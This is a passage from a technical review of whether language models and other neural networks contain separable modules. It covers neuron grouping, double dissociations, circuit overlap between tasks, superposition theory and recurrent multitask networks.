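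(average activation of neurons on their own group's texts) × (balance of group sizes),

where the second factor prevents one huge group from forming beside several tiny ones. It moves one neuron at a time to whichever group improves the product most, then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

With 10 groups, the results included groups for programming, mathematics and writing. With 20, the programming group split into several more specialised ones, such as code analysis and software systems. To test whether the groups were informative, Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the average activity of each group. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% when it used groups from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

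These results are weak evidence for modules. The algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so it would return non-overlapping groups even if every neuron served many functions. It also maximises each group's activity on its own texts, so high activity there is expected, and the main experiments include no comparison with shuffled activations. The classifier shows only that the groups' activity carries information about the topic. Armstrong and colleagues also found such information for academic subjects whose neurons were hardly separable. Yu and colleagues did not disable any group to see what it was needed for. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, which analysed links between skills and parts of language models, reached a more moderate conclusion. It found distinct clusters of parts, but not the highly localised specialisation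 of some biological brains.

### Whether a double dissociation proves a module

The strongest results in this area are double dissociations, such as those between Chinese and English or between language and formal reasoning. Neuropsychologists have long disputed what double dissociations prove. *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (Bullinaria, 2005) describes a classic case. One patient with brain damage could read all regular words and made-up words but only 47% of irregular words. Another could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Many researchers inferred that reading uses two modules, one that applies spelling rules and one that recognises whole words.

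Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used an artificial network to challenge the standard inference from double dissociations to separate modules. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network learned to connect written words with their meanings through feed-forward connections, which carried the signal from spelling towards meaning, and recurrent connections, which fed activity back into the network. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the recurrent connections and depended less on the feed-forward ones. Damage to the feed-forward connections mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly harmed concrete words. The standard inference would be that each kind of word had its own module, but both kinds used the whole network. Random damage to a single set of connections could even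 produce either deficit.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is more about terminology than conclusions. The two sets of connections contribute differently to the two kinds of word, so one could call them modules. In that case, the double dissociation correctly shows that the network has parts, but is misleading about what they do. Similarly, neurons in a language model whose loss harms physical but not social reasoning might do something that physical problems need more often, rather than being specialized for physical reasoning.

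In simulations of fully distributed networks, Bullinaria and Nick Chater found only single dissociations, in which regular items survived damage better than irregular ones. Some earlier simulations had produced double dissociations, but those networks were so small that single neurons acted as modules. However, Bullinaria allows that general damage to a distributed network can produce a double dissociation between common irregular words and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity both protect a word from damage.

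Two tasks can also appear to dissociate because they depend differently on one shared resource. Suppose mild damage to the resource reduces accuracy to 60% on task A and 95% on task B, while severe damage reduces it to 40% on A and 5% on B. The mildly damaged system does better on B than on A, and the severely damaged one does better on A than on B, even though the mildly damaged system outperforms the other on both tasks. To rule out this explanation, a researcher has to compare the two kinds of damage on each task as well as the two tasks after each kind of damage. Han and colleagues made both comparisons. Replacing language neurons lowered scores by 20.4 points on language tasks and 0.5 on the rest, while replacing other domains' neurons lowered language scores by only 0.4, so a single shared resource can't explain the result.

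Chance is another possible explanation. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) describe a network with a single mechanism that appears to show double dissociations, and argue that these are just the tails of a bell curve. If someone damages a network at random many times, a few cases will harm mostly task A and a few will harm mostly task B. This objection applies to hand-picked examples. In one, Han and colleagues disabled different neurons in Qwen2.5-32B and asked it about an overheated rubber band. The model gave the right physics in faulty grammar when its language neurons were disabled, and the wrong physics in good grammar when they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons instead. The objection is much weaker against averages over 2,070 combinations of tasks.

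Chater concluded that double dissociation cannot, as a general principle, reliably reveal the structure of a mind, and that each case needs its own assessment. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice listed several non-modular systems that can produce double dissociations. The one that best fits language models is a system of overlapping processing regions. If neurons differ by degrees in how much they contribute to two tasks, disabling those at one extreme harms mostly one task and disabling those at the other extreme harms mostly the other, even though no boundary lies between them. In such a system, the dissociation should weaken as more neurons are disabled at each extreme. Han and colleagues' losses follow this pattern, with damage to other domains rising from 8% of the same-domain damage when 0.05% of neurons are disabled to 39% when 5% are. Separate modules of very different sizes could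 produce a similar trend once the selection extended beyond the smaller ones, but the figures show no sign of a sharp edge at any of the four set sizes.

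## Comparing the circuits that different tasks use

A circuit can include neurons, attention heads and the connections between them, so it can show how components work together, which a list of important neurons does not. Comparing the circuits of two tasks can show whether the tasks share parts, and sometimes what a shared part does for each task.

### Finding and comparing circuits

Researchers use prompt pairs like those of Han and colleagues, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and its corrupted version, "The key on the cabinet". They patch a component by replacing its activation on one prompt with its activation on the other. If the model's answer changes, the component carries information that the task needs.

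Path patching separates a component's direct effect on the answer from its effects through later components. The experimenter patches one component, lets one later component respond to the change, and holds the others at their original values. The experimenter then inserts the later component's new activation into an ordinary run to measure how much the path between the two affects the answer. The process begins with the components that affect the output directly and works backwards to those that feed into them.

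Path patching needs several runs for every path, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching estimates the importance of all connections at once, by extending to connections the method that Han and colleagues used to score neurons:

score(*u* → *v*) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂m/∂vᵢₙ.

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are component *u*'s outputs on the two prompts, vᵢₙ is the input to a later component *v*, and m is the model's preference for the right answer. A refinement called EAP-IG averages the slope over several points between the two prompts, because the slope at one point can be near zero even when the full change affects m.

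The connections with the largest scores form the circuit. To check that they are enough, the experimenter runs the original prompt while every connection outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt. The circuit's faithfulness is

F = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted).

Suppose the full model prefers "are" to "is" by 0.7 after "keys" and by −0.7 after "key", a difference of 1.4. If the circuit alone gives a preference of 0.49 after "keys", which is 1.19 above −0.7, its faithfulness is 1.19/1.4, or 0.85.

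As with the string-editing circuits, researchers compare two circuits by their overlap (intersection over union, or IoU) and by the faithfulness of task B's circuit on prompts from task A. The faithfulness test uses only the list of connections from task B's circuit, since all the activations come from task A.

### A copying mechanism with two uses

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the circuits for two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The first task, indirect-object identification, uses sentences such as "Matthew and Robert were at school. Robert gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Matthew". In the second, the coloured-objects task, the model reads a description of three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and must name the colour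 of one of them.

In the names task, some heads detect that "Robert" occurs twice. Their output reaches three inhibition heads, which make later "mover" heads attend less to the repeated name. The mover heads copy the name they attend to most, so the model answers "Matthew". A negative mover head also lowers the score of "Robert" directly.

The coloured-objects circuit begins and ends in much the same way, with heads that detect the second mention of "pencil" and mover heads that copy a colour. In between, three content-gatherer heads pass on the identity of the object the question is about. When Merullo and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of a random choice among the three colours.

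Together the two circuits contain 32 attention heads, and 25 of them (78%) belong to both. Random sets of the same sizes, drawn from the model's 384 heads, would overlap by about 4%. But the comparison leaves out the MLP layers, and the researchers picked the two tasks because they expected them to need similar processes. They also examined a task in which the model chooses a plausible end year for a war. The circuit for that task has 18 components, relies heavily on MLP layers, and shares only four components with the coloured-objects circuit and three with the names circuit.

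The overlap does not show that the shared heads work the same way on both tasks. An intervention gave better evidence, although it targeted four heads outside the shared set (the three inhibition heads and the negative mover head). GPT-2 Medium always answered the coloured-objects questions with one of the three colours, but it chose the right one only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced the four heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7% without any new mistakes.

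The higher accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the experimenters used the right answers to decide where the heads should attend. The negative mover head lowers the score of anything it attends to, so changing its attention was bound to help, and that change alone raised accuracy to 78.1%. Changing only the inhibition heads, which work mainly through the shared mover heads, raised it to 81.5%. As the names circuit predicts, the mover heads' attention to the wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The mover heads therefore seem to copy whichever candidate the inhibition heads have not suppressed in both tasks.

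### Grammar, facts and situations

Circuits for a broader range of tasks have much less in common. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They drew on a theory that separates formal linguistic competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason, recall facts or follow a situation). Some neuroscientists hold that one brain network handles all formal processing and little else. If language models had such a network, formal circuits should overlap heavily with one another and very little with functional ones.

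The five formal tasks included subject–verb agreement and forming plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included the names and coloured-objects tasks and recalling capital cities. For each task, Hanna and colleagues kept the smallest set of top-scoring connections with a faithfulness of at least 85%. On average, this set contained 0.71% of a model's connections for subject–verb agreement and 3.00% for coloured objects.

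| Circuits compared | Median overlap (IoU) | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

These overlaps are well above chance, which is about 0.01 for two sets of 2%. Differences in circuit size also limit the overlaps, since the agreement and coloured-objects circuits could overlap by at most about 0.24. But formal circuits overlap with one another only slightly more than with functional ones, so there is little evidence here of a formal network. By contrast, Han and colleagues' neuron sets overlapped about ten times as much among language tasks as between language and other domains.

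The circuits for the names task, the coloured-objects task and a task about which box holds which object had an average overlap of 0.27, which is high for this study but far below the 78% in GPT-2 Medium. Apart from the difference in models, one likely reason for the gap is that two tasks can use the same heads but different connections between them.

Running each task's circuit on the other tasks gave clearer support for a division between formal and functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group that contained no functional tasks. They found the same grouping when they built circuits from whole components, or from the individual numbers in a component's output. But a typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of a model's performance on another formal task, so most of what each task needs lies outside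 the others' circuits.

Every circuit contained every MLP layer, and most of the connections common to all circuits ran between MLP layers, over the whole depth of the model. The paper calls this an "MLP backbone" and identifies it as the main source of overlap. But excluding it lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, so the rest of the circuits overlapped almost as much. Circuits for bare sums and for repeating random tokens still overlapped with formal circuits by 0.09 on average, so writing the functional tasks in English does not fully explain the overlap either.

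### Language and arithmetic

In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tried to separate the ability a task requires from the way the task is written. Models solved the same sums in digits and in words. They also spelled out expressions without calculating them, and identified which part of an expression to calculate first. In a similar task with sentences, they identified the main word of the innermost phrase. In a hypernym task, they named a category, such as "flower" for roses.

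The table gives faithfulness scores for some of these tasks in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Each circuit contains the top 2.5% of connections. A score can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that make the right answer less likely.

| Circuit for | Sums in digits | Spelling out | Parsing expressions | Parsing sentences | Subject–verb agreement | Hypernyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
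| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Spelling out | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Parsing expressions | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Parsing sentences | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Hypernyms | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.06 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

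The circuit for sums written in words does as well on sums written in digits as the circuit found for digits, so vocabulary alone does not determine which connections the model uses. The spelling circuit also does fairly well on sums, but this may be because 2.5% of connections is more than spelling needs. The spelling circuit's scores on other tasks fell when Kisako and colleagues kept only enough connections for a faithfulness of 85%.

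The paper concludes that language and arithmetic are largely dissociated in all five models tested. The circuits for sums support this, since they are almost useless for agreement and hypernyms. The evidence from the language circuits is less clear. In one model, the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's score, and the hypernym circuit does better on sums than on agreement. In another model, Gemma-2-2B, no language circuit scores above 0.09 on sums.

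The two parsing tasks were meant to favour shared circuitry, because sentences and arithmetic expressions both have nested structure. Neither circuit could do the other's task well. But the circuit for parsing expressions was also poor at sums, no better than the agreement circuit. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may calculate without first parsing the expression, perhaps with a collection of shortcuts. If so, the test provides little evidence about whether arithmetic and grammar could share a parser.

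### Whole components or single neurons

The choice of units can reverse the conclusion of a circuit comparison. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP layers with circuits made of single MLP neurons. Their six tasks included addition, Boolean logic, the names task and multiple-choice science questions, and their five main models had roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters.

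For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the units selected for at least half of the prompts. They measured consistency as the average share of a prompt's selected units that belonged to this circuit. To measure specificity, they set a task's circuit to zero, recorded the accuracy lost, and subtracted the average accuracy lost when they set the other tasks' circuits to zero. They did this with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which calculates the slopes by different rules.

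| Units | Scoring method | Median consistency | Loss beyond that from random units, as a share of normal accuracy | Extra loss from a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Components | RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Component circuits are consistent across prompts but barely specific to a task. When EAP-IG is used to find the circuits, ablating another task's circuit reduces performance on a task almost as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few of their neurons recur from prompt to prompt. Results were similar when ablation replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

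The size of the units explains much of this. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP layers with 9,216 neurons each. If two tasks each used 100 neurons in every layer, with no neuron in common, their overlap would be 1 for layers and 0 for neurons. Overlap in layers is therefore weak evidence that two tasks share a mechanism.

The size of the component circuits also made specificity hard to find. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, so the top 10% is about 24 components, nearly all of which were MLP layers. Circuits chosen this way can't differ much, and setting most of a model's MLP layers to zero would probably ruin any task. When the circuits held only 1% of components, ablating the addition circuit harmed addition selectively in most models. The RelP component circuits have a different problem, in that they mattered little more than random components.

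Addition also stood out when Li and Subramani compared pairs of component circuits, using only components selected for every prompt. They divided each pair into the components both circuits shared and those exclusive to each. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the components exclusive to the addition circuit removed 95% of accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. Ablating those exclusive to any other circuit damaged other tasks at least as much as that circuit's own task.

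Single neurons can be too fine a unit for comparing circuits. If a model uses different neurons for different numbers, each sum will appear to have its own circuit even if one mechanism handles them all. A similar problem arose with sparse autoencoder features, which are directions that a separately trained network extracts from the residual stream. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on the names task stayed at 100% after ablation of the 256 features common to most prompts, but ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less probable. Li and Subramani infer that the common features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name vary between prompts.

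The measured overlap between circuits also depends on the scoring method. The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23 on average, less than the 0.56 overlap between EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks.

### Reusable or entangled

Parts shared between tasks can be evidence for or against modularity. A shared part may be a reusable module that performs one operation for several tasks, as a function in a computer program does. Csordás and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse and found little. A shared part may instead be entangled, doing a different job in each task, so that changing it for one task disturbs the other in ways that its job in the first task does not explain. Some parts may also be shared only because nothing in the network works without them.

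Ablation does not tell these cases apart, because removing the part harms both tasks in all of them. Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies for assuming, without checking, that shared components are a sign of a shared algorithm. A researcher can distinguish the cases by testing whether the shared part does the same job in both tasks. This means describing the part's job in task A, using that description to predict what a particular change to the part or its input will do in task B, and then making the change. The mover heads in GPT-2 Medium passed a test of this kind, though only for one pair of similar tasks. An entangled part would fail it, because knowing its job in one task would not help predict its behaviour in the other.

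The components shared by all tasks have not been tested as thoroughly. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components common to all six tasks (14 MLP layers and three attention heads). One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it often does very little. Another attends to the digits in addition problems and to the names in the names task. It may be doing the same job in both, finding the tokens that matter, but attention patterns alone don't show what later components do with the information.

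The neuron results suggest that an MLP layer performs several functions rather than one that every task uses. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating a task's own neurons removed 55% to 72% of accuracy on the three multiple-choice tasks, while ablating another task's neurons removed 26% to 31%. Tasks that share a layer therefore depend on partly different neurons. These ablations cannot show whether the damage to other tasks comes from neurons that perform the same function for several tasks or from neurons that perform several functions.

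## Theory of how many mechanisms can share the same neurons

Superposition lets a layer store more features than it has neurons. Several groups have asked whether a network can also compute with these features, and how many mechanisms can share one set of neurons before they interfere too much with one another.

### Interference between random directions

Suppose a layer has D neurons and each feature has a random direction of length 1 in activation space. The next layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that feature's direction. A feature active at strength 1 adds 1 to its own reading and typically adds or subtracts about 1/√D in every other feature's reading, which is about 0.03 in a layer of 1,000 neurons. Such a layer has room for only 1,000 exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with D.

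When *k* other features are active, their contributions to a reading have random signs and partly cancel, so the total error is about √(*k*/D). The table gives this error for a layer of 1,000 neurons that also stores 10,000 inactive features.

| Active features | Typical interference | Inactive features that read above ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | none |
| 20 | 0.14 | about 2 |
| 50 | 0.22 | about 130 |
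| 100 | 0.32 | about 570 |

A nonlinear function can remove small errors completely. Let ReLU(*x*) be *x* when *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Two neurons are enough to compute

2 ReLU(*x* − ¼) − 2 ReLU(*x* − ¾),

which is exactly 0 for any *x* below ¼ and exactly 1 for any *x* above ¾. A reading of 0.14 becomes 0, and a reading of 0.86 becomes 1. Larger errors get through, so the method works only while few features are active at once. With 100 active features, the typical error is already too large.

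### Computing every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) count a layer as representing a feature only if some weighted sum of its activations equals the feature's value, 0 or 1, to within an error ε on every allowed input. A sum that is merely higher when the feature is present doesn't qualify, because the difference could be too small for the next layer to use.

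Hänni and colleagues' central task has *m* inputs, each 0 or 1, of which at most *s* are 1. The network must compute the AND of every pair, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. One neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), but with one neuron per pair, 1,000 inputs would need 499,500 neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the inputs and subtract 1 from the sum. To read the AND of two inputs, they average the neurons that connect to both.

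Suppose there are 10,000 neurons and each connects to a given input with probability 0.1. About 100 neurons then connect to both inputs in any given pair, and each neuron serves about 5,000 pairs. If inputs 1 and 7 are on and input 2 is off, a neuron that connects to all three falsely signals that 1 and 2 are both on. But only a tenth of the neurons for the pair (1, 2) also connect to input 7, so the average signal across those neurons is about 0.1 instead of 0. If ten other inputs are on along with input 1, the false signals add up to an average of 1, the same as a true AND would give.

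For any fixed *s*, Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons needed for an error below ε grows only as a power of log *m*, divided by ε². If the inputs are in superposition, this number grows roughly as √*m*/ε². These results describe very large networks. The proof of the first result uses a multiple of log⁸*m*/ε² neurons. For 1,000 inputs, log⁸*m* alone is about 5 million, ten times the number of pairs of inputs.

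A network with random weights also passes the test if it is wide enough. Every AND can then be read from its neurons, even though the network was never trained to compute them. A simple classifier can therefore read features that the network never uses.

### Deeper networks and an upper limit

In a deep network, the errors of one layer enter the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore alternate layers that compute ANDs with layers that shrink the errors. They prove that a network can carry out a Boolean circuit with *m* gates per layer, using two network layers for each circuit layer and a width of about

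*m*^(2/3) *s*²,

ignoring constants and logarithms. The error stays below ε on all but a negligible fraction of the inputs for which at most *s* features are active at every step. By this rough formula, a million gates per layer need 90,000 neurons if three features are active at a time. With ten active features they need a million, and sharing saves nothing.

In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) studied a network that must compute a chosen list of *m*′ ANDs, with its inputs, neurons and outputs all in superposition. Their method assigns each AND a small random set of neurons, called its code, and sends both of the AND's inputs to those neurons. Every neuron in the code computes the same AND, and averaging over them reduces the noise from other codes that share some of the same neurons. A threshold then removes the remaining noise, so the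 results are exact and further layers can use them.

If at most a fixed number of inputs are active, this takes at most a constant times √*m*′ log *m*′ neurons per layer and a constant number of layers. Inputs that appear in very many ANDs need separate treatment, because their codes would otherwise fill the layer with noise. Allowing *v* active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by a further factor of about *v*2^*v* log *m*. This factor is specific to one method, and the approximate construction of Hänni and colleagues needs only a factor of *s*² to allow more active inputs.

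Adler and Shavit also prove a limit that applies to any method. Networks that compute different lists of ANDs must have different weights, so the weights need enough bits to specify the list. Choosing one pair out of 499,500 takes about 19 bits, so a list of 100,000 pairs takes about 1.9 million. If each weight holds 8 bits, a square layer needs nearly 500 neurons to hold the list. In general, *n* neurons per layer can compute at most a constant times *n*²/log *n* features, whereas the number they can store grows exponentially with *n*. The limit does not apply to computing every pair, because there is no list to specify and because the readouts, one for each pair, lie outside the layer whose neurons Hänni and colleagues count.

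### Many small circuits in one network

The mechanisms that researchers look for in trained networks usually take several steps, so they are better modeled as small networks embedded in a larger one. *Superposition of many models into one* (Cheung, Terekhov et al., 2019) stored many models in one set of weights and retrieved them individually. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) proposed a way for many circuits to share a network, but miscalculated how errors spread between layers. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected the calculation.

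They start with T circuits, each *d* neurons wide, and embed them in a network D neurons wide, where D is less than T*d*. They copy each circuit neuron onto S neurons of the large network and read it by averaging the copies. Neurons of the same circuit never share a network neuron, and neurons of different circuits share at most one. The construction rests on four assumptions:

- At most *z* circuits are active on any input, and *z* is much smaller than D/*d*.
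- The neurons of an inactive circuit are all at zero.
- An inactive circuit ignores small amounts of noise.
- The weights of different circuits are unrelated.

In an active circuit, the typical error at layer *l*, from the second layer on, is then about

√((*l* − 1)*z*T) · *d*/D.

All T circuits appear in this formula because the weights of an inactive circuit remain in the network. Signals from the active circuits leak into the inactive ones and return as noise in the next layer. If the inactive circuits did not suppress this noise, the error would grow by a factor of about √(T*d*/D) per layer, which is more than 1 whenever the circuits outnumber the available neurons.

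To keep even the worst errors small, T can be at most about

D²/(*z*²*d*²),

up to logarithms. Since D² is the number of weights in a layer of the large network and *d*² the number in a layer of one circuit, capacity depends on weights rather than neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq warn that the formula may not hold if some circuits use the outputs of others, as mechanisms in real networks often do.

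Suppose a network 10,000 neurons wide holds 4,000 circuits that are each ten neurons wide, with eight copies of every circuit neuron. If circuits could not share neurons, only 1,000 would fit, even with one copy of each circuit neuron. Each circuit uses 80 network neurons, and each network neuron serves about 32 circuits, so no network neuron is specialised. The circuits are still nearly independent. Silencing all 80 network neurons of one circuit stops that circuit from working, but every neuron in the other circuits keeps at least seven of its eight copies. Silencing a single network neuron would have little effect on any circuit. With five circuits active, the typical error is about 0.14 at the second layer and doubles by the fifth. With 100 active, it is about 0.63 at the second layer, and the circuits can no longer work separately.

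In this construction, a neuron can take part in dozens of mechanisms, and intervening on the right set of neurons can still approximately isolate one of them. How well this works depends on which other mechanisms are active. Two mechanisms that pass a double dissociation on simple prompts could interfere with each other on inputs that activate many mechanisms at once.

These estimates leave out constant factors, which matter in practice. *Rotations in Superposition*, a later post, tests the framework with hand-coded weights. According to a comment on that post, the framework works when T(*d*/D)² is below 0.004. The example above is right at this limit. The limit implies that a network must be more than 250 times as wide as each circuit before its circuits can have more neurons in total than the network itself. Other designs may do better under narrower conditions. *Ping Pong Computation in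 Superposition* (Gibson, 2025) describes one with no noise, for networks in which exactly one circuit is active at a time.

### What small trained networks learn

These constructions show what is possible, but training might not find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether both inputs in any of eight pairs were on. The network learned overlapping codes much like those of Adler and Shavit. The pair of inputs 3 and 11 used six neurons, one of which also responded to three other pairs. Inputs 3 and 4, which were not a pair, shared only two of these neurons, and another neuron with a negative output weight cancelled most of the false signal.

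The network had enough neurons to give each pair its own, so a shortage of neurons can't explain why it mixed the pairs. Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds shared codes more often because there are many more of them than dedicated ones. They also trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons to detect combinations of four inputs. Errors began when the number of combinations reached the number of neurons, so these networks showed little of the extra capacity that the theory allows.

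In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the task of Hänni and colleagues and found a different solution. The main version had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs of inputs. Every neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically 0.1 and −0.25, and contributed to every answer. For each pair, the output layer added the neurons that had the same weight for both inputs and subtracted the others.

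For instance, suppose the neurons have a bias (a constant added to each sum) of 0.05, and ignore the other inputs. If only one input of the pair is on, two of the four kinds of neuron have an activation of 0.15, but they have opposite signs in the readout and cancel. If both are on, the neurons with two positive weights have an activation of 0.25, which the other neurons only partly cancel. No set of neurons belongs to any one pair, so silencing neurons can't isolate a single AND. An experimenter could at best remove a direction, which would slightly disturb other pairs, since 4,950 directions can't all be perpendicular in a layer of 1,000 neurons.

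Newgas calculates that the dense solution is less noisy than the sparse one when few inputs are active, because it averages over more neurons. Training appeared to favor the dense solution even when there was one neuron available for every pair of inputs. With ten or more inputs active, and no more neurons than inputs, the networks often computed only a crude sum of the two inputs. The dense solution is evidence against the idea that a circuit is always a small subset of a network's connections. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, because the theorem's formula for the share of connections, taken literally with natural logarithms, gives about two thirds for a network of this size.

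Both experiments used a single hidden layer, but the noise that most limits the embedded circuits appears only from the second layer on. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that deeper networks need sparse connections because any neuron that passes on a signal also passes on noise. In preliminary experiments, Linsefors found that one-layer networks learned dense connections on clean inputs but sparse ones when the inputs were noisy, as they would be in a later layer.

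The loss function used in training also matters. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, each active 2% of the time. The task comes from a toy model that Braun and colleagues designed to test methods for splitting weights into parts. Bhagat and colleagues had shown that the original model's apparent advantage came from a connection that bypassed the neurons, not from computation in superposition.

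Without that connection, and with the usual squared error, the network learned half of the functions perfectly and did not learn the others. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. When they moved the activations for one function onto the neurons of another with an equally long code, the second function's output was always the strongest. The network's fourth-power error was about 26 times lower than that of the best solution they tried without superposition. Every exponent they tried above 2 gave a similar result.

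In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson (2026) also found sparse codes in a small network trained to mark a few items from a large vocabulary, but did not fully explain how the network works. *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models* describes a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names. The trained network only partly used the mechanism its designers had built by hand.

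For language models, the evidence is much less direct. Heimersheim and Mendel found that small changes to the activations of GPT-2 small often barely change its output, which Hänni and colleagues regard as weak evidence of error correction. But about 20% of GPT-2's MLP neurons are active at a time, far more than in Linsefors and Bushnaq's embedding. Linsefors and Bushnaq reply that pairs of active neurons can also cancel noise, as in the two-neuron function above. They therefore expect each circuit to use few neurons, but they do not expect few neurons to be active at a time. It is also unknown whether most features in real networks are active rarely enough for any of these constructions to work.

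## Searching for modules in directions of activation space

Experiments that disable neurons, heads or connections can miss parts that lie along other directions in activation space. An experimenter can delete a direction as easily as a neuron, but first has to find the right direction among infinitely many.

### Deleting a neuron and deleting a direction

In the first four-neuron network described earlier, the last two hidden neurons carry *a*, the answer to task A, along the direction (1, 1)/√2 and *b*, the answer to task B, along (1, −1)/√2. Setting either neuron to zero harms performance on both tasks, while deleting either direction removes only the task whose answer it carries.

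The experimenter deletes a direction **v** of length 1 by subtracting (**h** · **v**)**v** from the layer's activations **h**. For example, when *a* and *b* are both 1, the activations are (2, 0). Deleting task A's direction leaves (1, −1). The output layer then computes 0 for task A and the correct answer, 1, for task B.

A rotation is enough here because the two directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that task A uses (1, 0) and task B uses (1, 1)/√2, which are 45 degrees apart. The next layer can still recover *a* as *h*₁ − *h*₂ and *b* as √2*h*₂. But if the experimenter deletes (1, 0) for task A and the perpendicular direction (0, 1) for task B, the second deletion changes the value the next layer recovers for task A from *a* to *a* + 0.71*b*. No other perpendicular pair fully separates the tasks either. An invertible map that isn't a rotation can turn **h** into (*a*, *b*), which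 lets the experimenter set each number to zero separately.

### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

The best evidence for such hidden directions comes from recurrent networks trained on tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. In one task, the network receives a direction on a circle as input and must output that direction after a delay. In the "anti" version of this task, it must output the opposite direction.

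In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained single networks on 20 tasks of this kind. Many of the networks developed clusters of neurons, and silencing one cluster harmed the tasks that needed a particular computation but not others. Clusters were common when the neurons used the softplus function, ln(1 + e^*x*), which is always positive and has no upper limit, but rare when they used tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1.

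*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) examines how the activations of similar networks change over time. The researchers looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activation that stay the same as long as the input does. A ring of fixed points can store the direction of a stimulus, because the activations settle at one point on the ring and stay there after the stimulus disappears. Driscoll and colleagues call such a structure, together with the activity around it, a dynamical motif.

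To test whether two tasks used the same motif, they changed, in small steps, the input that identifies the task from one task to the other, and followed the fixed points. In a network trained on the memory task and its anti version, the ring of fixed points moved smoothly and never disappeared, which suggests that both tasks used the same memory. Larger networks without noise also shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons doesn't explain the sharing.

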